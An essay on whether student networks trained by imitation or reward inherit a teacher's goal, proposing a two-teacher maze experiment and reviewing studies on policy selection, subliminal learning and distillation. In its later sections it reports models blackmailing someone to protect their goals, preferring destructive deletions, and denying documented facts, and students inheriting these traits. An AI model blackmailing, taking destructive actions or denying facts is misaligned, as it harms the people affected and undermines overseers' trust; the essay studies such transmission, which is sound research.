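If a student has preferences among objects, its choices between some pairs should predict its choices between others. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object X a score V_X, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

This is the Elo formula from chess ratings. Under it, the odds of choosing A over C must equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C. For example, if an agent chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, both odds are 4 to 1, so it should choose A over C at odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time.

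They fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its 276 pairs of objects and used them to predict the rest. On average, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding pairs where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. They set the score for reaching no object to zero, so an object's score also shows whether the agent is more likely to reach it than to reach nothing.

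Brown and Young placed the agent and both objects at random in each maze, so a habit of moving in one direction would not favour either object. The wall-hugger would reach whichever object came first on its route, and over many mazes it would choose each about half the time. Its scores for all the objects would be nearly equal, showing that it has no preference among them. With 100 mazes per pair, the choice rates for the two objects would still differ by 10 points or more in about a third of pairs by chance. In those pairs, the scores would predict which object it chose more often no better than a coin toss.

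Coherent choices show that a student has preferences, but not that they match its teacher's. To test whether they match, an experimenter can compare the student's and teacher's scores for each object. This works well for gems, lines and dishes, but a corner is harder to include because it can't be moved to a random square.

### Changing the maze to separate the two

These measures give misleading results for the wall-hugger mainly when its routine is also a good way to reach the goal. An experimenter can change the maze so that following the routine and pursuing the goal require different moves, and then apply the same measures.

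New starting positions are the easiest change, as the 5×5 room shows. Mirroring the maze can also help tell a goal from a copied routine, and it keeps the maze equally hard. Arghal and colleagues tested a language model agent, GPT-OSS-20B, in text gridworlds after reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected its performance. For the mouse, the best reflection is across the diagonal through the upper right corner, because it leaves that corner in place. A corner-runner should be about as efficient as before, but the wall-hugger now goes round the maze the other way, so its route may become much longer or shorter.

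Blocking the usual route tests whether the student can find another. The maze must have loops, because in a loop-free maze any block on the route seals off the corner. Since the student sees the entire maze from the start, one that takes the whole route into account can turn off well before the block, while the wall-hugger's moves stay the same until it gets there. An experimenter can also close a gap ten squares away and check whether the student's move probabilities change at once.

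Removing the proxy target works best when it is a movable object. If a student seeks the dish, taking the dish away should change its route, while a student that copied a series of turns would keep making them. The corner can't be removed, but adding rows and columns can turn it into an interior square of a larger maze. A student that still goes to the old position has learned a fixed position on the screen, while one that goes to the new corner has learned something more general. The teacher needs the same test, since it may have learned either.

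An experimenter can also leave an object in place but make it useless. Arghal and colleagues removed a locked door from a maze and left its key. Their agent still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The agent nearly always reached the goal, so return alone would hardly have revealed this attraction. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up that key in 67.3% of trials.

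Finally, an experimenter can let the student continue past the point where training trials ended, as the permeable wall did in CoinRun. A student that stays near the empty corner behaves as if the corner were its goal, while the wall-hugger follows the top wall away from it. This test is only suggestive on its own, because the teacher's training trials also ended at the corner, so the teacher may wander off too.

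### Reading the network or the policy

All these tests infer a goal from behaviour. Examining the network's internal activity can show whether the information needed for that goal is present and whether the network uses it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined 128 channels about halfway through a maze-solving network and found 11 that tracked the cheese's location, which the wall-hugger would not need to know. Replacing the activity of these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the network's behaviour.

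The corner is harder to find in this way because it never moves, so the student's internal activity doesn't have to track its position. But the mouse's distance from the corner and the direction of the shortest route to it do vary. If the student seeks the corner, a small *probe* network trained on its internal activity may be able to predict both in new mazes. A wall-hugger's activity need not encode either, since it only has to track the nearby walls.

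Examining a network's internal activity can also distinguish a student that has no goal from one that misreads the maze. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the map of the grid from their agent's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid. Some moves would match by chance, though, because often two of the four possible moves are good. Changing the internal activity affected the agent's choices only when they changed all layers at once, so their probes alone don't show that the agent used the map information they decoded.

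An experimenter can avoid much of this uncertainty by training a policy that people can read directly. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that uses reward to train a decision tree, which chooses each move through a series of simple if-then conditions. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and both were always in the same places. The tree solved the task, but its conditions showed that it would fail if those places changed, and in tests it got stuck. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) includes the same case study. Both works call this goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck better fits the definition of a capability failure, and the tree seems to have learned a routine.

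A tree for the wall-hugger would be just as revealing, since its conditions would test only nearby walls and the last move. However, Marton notes that decision trees struggle with complex inputs such as images, so they suit small gridworlds better than Procgen's pixels. Distilling an existing network into a tree is no substitute, because the tree would be another student trained by imitation. It may lose part of the policy, and it might contain rules that the original network doesn't follow.

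## Comparing imitation-trained and reward-trained students

Once an experimenter can tell a goal from a copied routine, they can test whether the training method makes a difference. A reward-trained student has to find out for itself which moves work, and that search might give it a goal, or at least a skill, that an imitation-trained student would not get from labelled moves.

### Navigation to new targets

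Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, compared the two methods directly, using agents that navigate simulated homes. Each agent saw the rooms from its own position and received the direction and distance to a target. The PPO agents and the imitators had the same kind of network, except for the critic, which only PPO needs. Both trained on the same 2,000 pairs of starting point and target in each of four homes.

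On pairs from training, the imitators reached the target about 96% of the time. On new pairs in the same homes, the PPO agents succeeded 96.75% of the time and the imitators did worse. The PPO agents also did better in 14 homes that neither kind of agent had seen. Song also measured how direct the routes were, multiplying each success by the shortest possible length divided by the length walked. An agent that walks 12.5 metres when 10 would do scores 0.8. Doubling the number of demonstrations almost closed the gap in directness, but the imitators still succeeded much less often.

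However, the imitators copied a planner that computes shortest routes from a map, not the PPO agent, so the comparison changes the teacher as well as the training method. The planner never makes a mistake, so its routes contain no examples of recovering from one, whereas the PPO agents had practised in the places where their own mistakes took them. The results are consistent with this explanation, since the imitators' directness score equalled their success rate, which means that they succeeded only by shortest routes.

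Song prefers another explanation, that reward training combines parts of different trajectories, mostly failed ones, into routes the agent has never taken. An agent sent to the kitchen that ends up in the hall has still learned something about reaching the hall. Song attributes this to temporal-difference learning, in which the critic's estimates build on one another. But the paper's advantage formula adds up the rewards of a single trajectory and subtracts only the critic's estimate for the current state, so it allows little combining of this kind. The PPO agents also benefited from map information, because their reward at each step included the change in their shortest-route distance to the target. Without that term, they failed completely.

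A fairer test would distil the PPO agent itself, using its actions to label the states that the student reaches. If this student still fell behind on new pairs, reward training would be contributing something that the labels lack. Even then, the result would be about skill, because all of Song's agents received the target as an input and didn't have to learn which goal to pursue.

### How reward selects among policies

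A different way for reward to matter is by choosing among goals that a network already has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, call this *policy selection*. They describe a model as a weighted mixture of policies, as in the earlier case of a student with mixed goals. The policies are fixed, and training can change only their weights, through the numbers η_i:

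$$w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

If policy i earns an average reward r_i in training, the mixture earns J = Σ w_i r_i, and following the gradient of J changes each η_i at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-J)$$

Policies gain weight when they earn more than the current average reward, and every policy that earns less than the maximum eventually loses all of its weight. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight pulls further ahead for as long as training continues.

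This applies to the corner maze, where both goals earn the same reward in training. Suppose a student starts as a mixture of a corner-runner with weight 0.4, a cheese-seeker with weight 0.2 and a wanderer with weight 0.4 that never reaches anything. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. By the time reward training has reduced the wanderer's weight to 0.01, the other two weights are about 0.88 and 0.11. The ratio of corner-runner to cheese-seeker has grown from 2:1 to about 8:1, although the corner-runner never earned more reward than the cheese-seeker in any training maze.

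Imitation would do the same in this model. An imitator maximizes the log probability of reproducing the recorded route. If the corner-runner and the cheese-seeker would both take that route and the wanderer would not, that probability is again J. The gradient of log J is the gradient of J divided by J, so the weights pass through the same values, only faster. Reward is therefore no better than imitation at selecting a goal here, and the two methods differ only when the levels include some where the corner-runner and the cheese-seeker would take different routes.

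To test policy selection in a real network, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on multiple-choice questions tagged A or B. The training answers came from two invented characters. Alice answers questions tagged A correctly and refuses those tagged B, and Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time.

The researchers then trained the model with a reward for correct answers, using only questions tagged A. It came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions tagged A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on questions tagged B. The questions differed only in their tags, so the model had not lost the ability to answer those tagged B. When the researchers trained it only on questions tagged B, it came to answer as Bob instead, and the accuracy changes reversed.

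If Alice's share doubled, accuracy on the A questions should have roughly doubled too. Barzdukas and colleagues explain that their accuracy tests always took the model's most probable answer, which magnifies small imbalances in the mixture. In preliminary runs that sampled answers from the model's probabilities, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60. This is another reason to have maze students sample their moves in some tests.

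The pattern also held with twenty characters, each of which answered questions under only three of six tags. Rewarding correct answers for three tags selected the one character that answered all three, and accuracy on the other three tags fell to 0. In another version, the tags were years and each character refused questions after its own cutoff. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 moved the model to later cutoffs but left its accuracy on 2027 at 0. By analogy, a student trained with cheese in one new place after another might learn to find it only in those places.

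These mixtures are artificial because the researchers installed both characters by imitation and gave them names, so reward selected among existing policies that were easy to tell apart. The experiment shows that reward can select a policy that behaves badly outside training, but it doesn't show that labels would have selected a different one. Fine-tuning the mixed model on correct answers to the A questions, with Alice's name removed, would be the natural comparison.

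### Goals that persist through later training

A student's earlier training can also determine which goal it ends up with. In Brown and Young's study, most of the maze agents trained on one coloured shape for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. They often kept their preferences for the first object's features. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it any reward in the second stage.

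When the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and its preference for the new feature developed poorly. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than it had before the switch, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

Brown and Young account for both effects with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object changes those values until the total reaches a fixed level. If all features are equally easy to learn, each of the object's two features gains half of the shortfall. Suppose the level is 2 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a blue diamond brings blue and diamond to 1 each. Training on a red cross then brings red and cross to 1 each, without changing blue or diamond. But if the agent trains on a red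 diamond first, red is already at 1 when training on the red cross begins. The shortfall is then only 1, so red rises to 1.5 and cross reaches only 0.5.

The full model, which allows some features to be learned faster than others and to affect one another, predicted the agents' choices considerably better than a version that ignored the first stage. A version that ignored only the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so order had a small effect overall. In these runs, the second-stage mazes never contained the first object, so the agents never lost reward by acting on their old preferences for it.

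Both stages used reward, and nobody knows whether a goal acquired by imitation would last as well as one acquired through reward. If it did, a student that imitated a mouse that runs to the corner, and then trained on reward in mazes with cheese in the corner, would keep running to the corner because doing so would still earn reward. This student is worth testing as a separate condition, but it can't replace a reward-trained student, which has to start without any influence from a teacher.

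### The two-teacher experiment

Song's comparison changed too many factors at once, and the other two studies had no teacher agent whose goal a student might inherit. An experiment that separates these factors can use the Cheese in the Corner gridworld and start with two teachers.

Two teachers start from the same random weights. One trains with no distinguishing levels and learns to run to the corner, while the other trains with enough of them to learn to seek the cheese. The experimenter confirms their goals on distinguishing levels and then compares them on non-distinguishing levels, where they should earn similar returns and usually choose the same move. The experimenter should also record the average KL divergence between their move probabilities on the non-distinguishing levels, which measures how much soft labels could reveal about a teacher's goal.

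One pair of teachers isn't enough, because two networks can differ in ways unrelated to their goals, and students can pick up those differences. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes two small language model teachers that both preferred lions but had acquired the preference in different ways. The paper reports that both passed the preference to students trained on soft labels for their own text, but that one teacher's students also ended their texts too early. With a single pair of mice, a quirk like this could be mistaken for an effect of the goal.

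**The imitation-trained students.** Each teacher trains students that vary in three ways:

- The distinguishing share of the student's training levels is 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 100%.
- The labels are either the teacher's chosen actions or its full probabilities.
- The student starts either from the random weights that its teacher had before training or from fresh ones.

All the imitation-trained students learn on states they reach themselves, as the reward-trained students do, which removes one of the confounds in Song's study. The experimenter also excludes any level where walls seal off the cheese.

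The reward-trained students have the same network design as the imitators and train on the same mixes of levels. The experimenter compares the two groups at equal competence, for example by testing each student at the point in training when it first solved 95% of new corner-cheese mazes. Otherwise, a reward-trained student that just needed more practice would look like one without a goal.

The reward-trained students' reward has to come from the maze. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model only on its own outputs, each scored by another model, and it still took on a hidden trait of the scoring model. If the teacher's critic scored the maze students, the teacher could influence them in a similar way.

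**Students of a planner.** Another group of students imitates a program that picks at random among the shortest routes to the cheese. When the distinguishing share is zero, these are also the shortest routes to the corner, so the labels favour neither goal. If these students run competently to one place when the cheese moves, imitation can produce goal-directed behaviour even from such labels. If they get lost but equally practised reward-trained students do not, reward probably contributes to that behaviour.

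Each training run counts as one observation, because testing one student in 1,000 mazes gives a precise rate for that student but very little information about the next one. In the main experiment of Dang and colleagues, the standard deviation between training runs was about 26 percentage points, so an experimenter would need about 13 students of each kind to reduce the standard error of the difference between two groups to 10 percentage points. Thirteen pairs of teachers, with one student per teacher in each condition, would mean training 520 imitators. That is a lot, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained even more agents in their small mazes.

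### Measuring transmission

Let p_proxy(s) be the average rate at which students of the corner-running teachers reach the corner first on distinguishing test levels, when the distinguishing share of the students' training levels was s. Let p_intended(s) be the same rate for students of the cheese-seeking teachers. Transmission is the difference:

$$\Delta(s)=p_{\text{proxy}}(s)-p_{\text{intended}}(s)$$

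Two invented results for s = 0 show how to read this comparison. Suppose first that students of corner-running teachers choose the corner 80% of the time, and students of cheese-seeking teachers choose it 75% of the time. Someone who tested only the first group would conclude that students inherit the wrong goal. But the second group chooses the corner almost as often, even though its teachers seek the cheese, so nearly all of the effect is shared bias. If individual students vary by about 10 points, the standard error of the difference with 13 students in each group is about 4 points, so a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

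Now suppose the rates are 90% and 10%. The students have the same design and train on the same kind of levels, and only their teachers' goals differ systematically. The 80-percentage-point difference therefore means that most of the students have their goal because their teacher had it.

What the difference means depends on s. When s is zero, students can only pick up the teacher's goal through finer details such as the soft labels. At 10%, students get examples of where the teacher goes when the cheese is elsewhere, so a large difference would be unsurprising. The small shares in between are informative because a student can ignore rare levels without raising its loss much, as the corridor example showed.

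The experiment would also show whether students of a cheese-seeking teacher switch to the cheese at a smaller share than the roughly 10% that reward-trained agents needed in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They might, because an imitator gets a label for every move and doesn't have to find the cheese by chance first.

The three views predict different results. Unless otherwise noted in a row of the table, the student's training levels have a distinguishing share of zero, and the test mazes have the cheese away from the corner.

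| Measurement | Student inherits the goal | Student copies surface behaviour | Student settles on its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students of corner-running teachers | Go to the corner | Often reach neither | Go wherever their biases favour, probably the corner |
| Students of cheese-seeking teachers | Go to the cheese | Often reach neither | Go to the same places as the other group |
| Soft labels instead of actions | Larger difference between the groups | Closer copying on familiar levels only | Little change |
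| Teacher's initial weights instead of fresh ones | Larger difference | Little change | Both groups may shift together |
| A small share of distinguishing levels | Difference grows quickly | Students follow the teacher only in similar levels | Little difference until the share is large |
| Reward-trained students | Resemble only the group whose teachers share their goal | Are more competent in unfamiliar mazes | Go to the same places as both groups |

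If students with fresh weights inherit only what is explicit in the labels, the inheritance view predicts almost no difference at a share of zero, except for students that start from the teacher's initial weights. The surface view also makes weaker predictions here than it would for students that saw only finished routes.

A strong shared bias towards the corner could make transmission hard to detect, as a high baseline did in an experiment by Dang and colleagues. When their agents had only one alternative to a destructive action, the untrained model chose the destructive action 77.2% of the time and the biased teacher's students chose it 82.7% of the time. With five alternatives, the rates were 9.2% and 49.9%. Repeating the student comparison in the yellow-line maze, where biases are weaker, would guard against this.

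### Published experiments that come close

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run this experiment in a gridworld or a Procgen game. Several studies of language models include parts of it.

The closest study, by Dang and colleagues, had no students trained on reward. It used one teacher that prefers to delete and another that prefers reversible actions, and each group of students leaned the way its teacher did. When tasks called for deletion, the second teacher's students still took the reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.7% for the first teacher's students. But the filter removed only destructive plans, so the preference for reversible actions remained visible in the data, and ordinary imitation could explain why students picked it up. Destructive choices also increased in larger models, from 3.8% in the untrained model to 33.1% after training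 with 14 billion parameters, and from 6.6% to 22.8% with 32 billion.

*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* includes something like the missing control without a teacher. It reports which AI model a single base model claims to be after fine-tuning on answers from different sources. After training on human-written answers, the model identified itself as GPT in 45.5% of samples and as Claude in 2.8%. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the GPT figure to 70.5%, and training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers raised the Claude figure to 52.8%. An experimenter who tested only GPT-4o might have attributed the whole 70.5% to the teacher, although most of it appears without a model as teacher. The rise for Claude is much better evidence of transmission. Answers from three other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had little effect, so transmission can depend on the teacher even for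 the same student.

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, ran an experiment close to varying the distinguishing share. The main teacher was a Qwen model that often denies documented facts about topics censored in China. A Llama student trained on about 20,000 of its answers denied about 35% of such facts, up from 1% before training, even though a filter had removed the few answers that touched on China. Conmy then added 660 questions about China, about 3% of the total. When Qwen answered them, the student's denial rate rose to 48%. When a more honest Gemma model answered them instead, the rate fell to about 5%. A small share of examples on which the two teachers differ was therefore enough to determine whether the student often denied these facts, even though the rest of the data still came from Qwen.

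The students in that work came from different model families than their teachers, so shared initial weights can't easily explain what they picked up. Results still varied widely between students. A Gemma teacher was tested in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to protect its goals, and it blackmailed almost every time. After training on the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts, a Qwen student blackmailed in at most 1% of trials, while a Nemotron student went from about 5% to 26%. Conmy doesn't know why they differed. The Qwen student had less earlier chat training, but it engaged with the scenario as the Nemotron student did.

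### From small networks to language models

Results from mazes may carry over to language models because data that fits two goals is ambiguous for a student of any size, and both kinds of student use the same losses as their language model counterparts. In a maze, an experimenter also knows both goals, can make the teachers agree in training, and can do enough runs to tell a real effect from chance, all of which are difficult with a large model.

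Maze results can also show which conclusions are unsafe. Redwood Research's *The distillation double bind* (2026) considers distilling a model that may be misaligned. If the misalignment transfers, developers might get a student that is easier to catch, and if it doesn't, they might get a capable and harmless replacement. Shared bias would complicate both cases. A student could be misaligned even if its teacher was not, so catching the student would be weaker evidence against the teacher. A student that didn't inherit its teacher's misalignment could also still have a bad goal. A maze experiment that found strong shared bias would show that developers can't rule it out in language models by argument, though it wouldn't show how common it is there.

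The main reason for caution is that a language model student starts out pretrained. Barzdukas and colleagues relate their mixtures to the idea that a pretrained model already contains many *personas*, which later training selects among. A fresh maze student has to learn to pursue the corner before it can prefer it, whereas a language model may only need a push towards a persona it has already learned. This could make it much easier for a language model to inherit the teacher's goal, because a few details in the data might be enough to select the persona. It could also make students more likely to diverge, as the models in the behaviour-compatible training experiments did.

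The known routes of transmission also differ. The vector that carried preferences in Blank and colleagues' experiments depends on internal structure that a randomly initialized network lacks before training. Maze students that start with their teacher's initial weights are closer to language model students that share their teacher's pretrained weights, but the maze students' initial weights are random and contain no concepts yet.

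A maze experiment might also overstate how far a goal generalizes. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment from fine-tuning appears more readily when the test prompts have a similar underlying structure to the training prompts. The test mazes differ from the training mazes only in the position of the cheese, while deployed language models face situations that differ from their training data in many more ways.

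Even among language models, results don't carry over reliably. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the transmission of animal preferences but found that the effect varied across traits, tasks and models. A transmission rate of 30% in mazes is therefore not a sound estimate for a language model. Results about direction, such as soft labels increasing transmission or shared bias outweighing transmission at small shares, are more likely to hold in language models, and researchers could check them there with a few expensive runs.

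Researchers could also make the maze students more like language models. They could first train one network to reach many different objects and places, with an input that specifies the target. Copies of that network, with the input removed, would then become both teachers and students. These students would start out able to pursue many goals, much as a pretrained model starts out with many personas. If the difference between the two teachers' students was very different from the one found with fresh weights, researchers would have good reason not to apply the original result to pretrained models.
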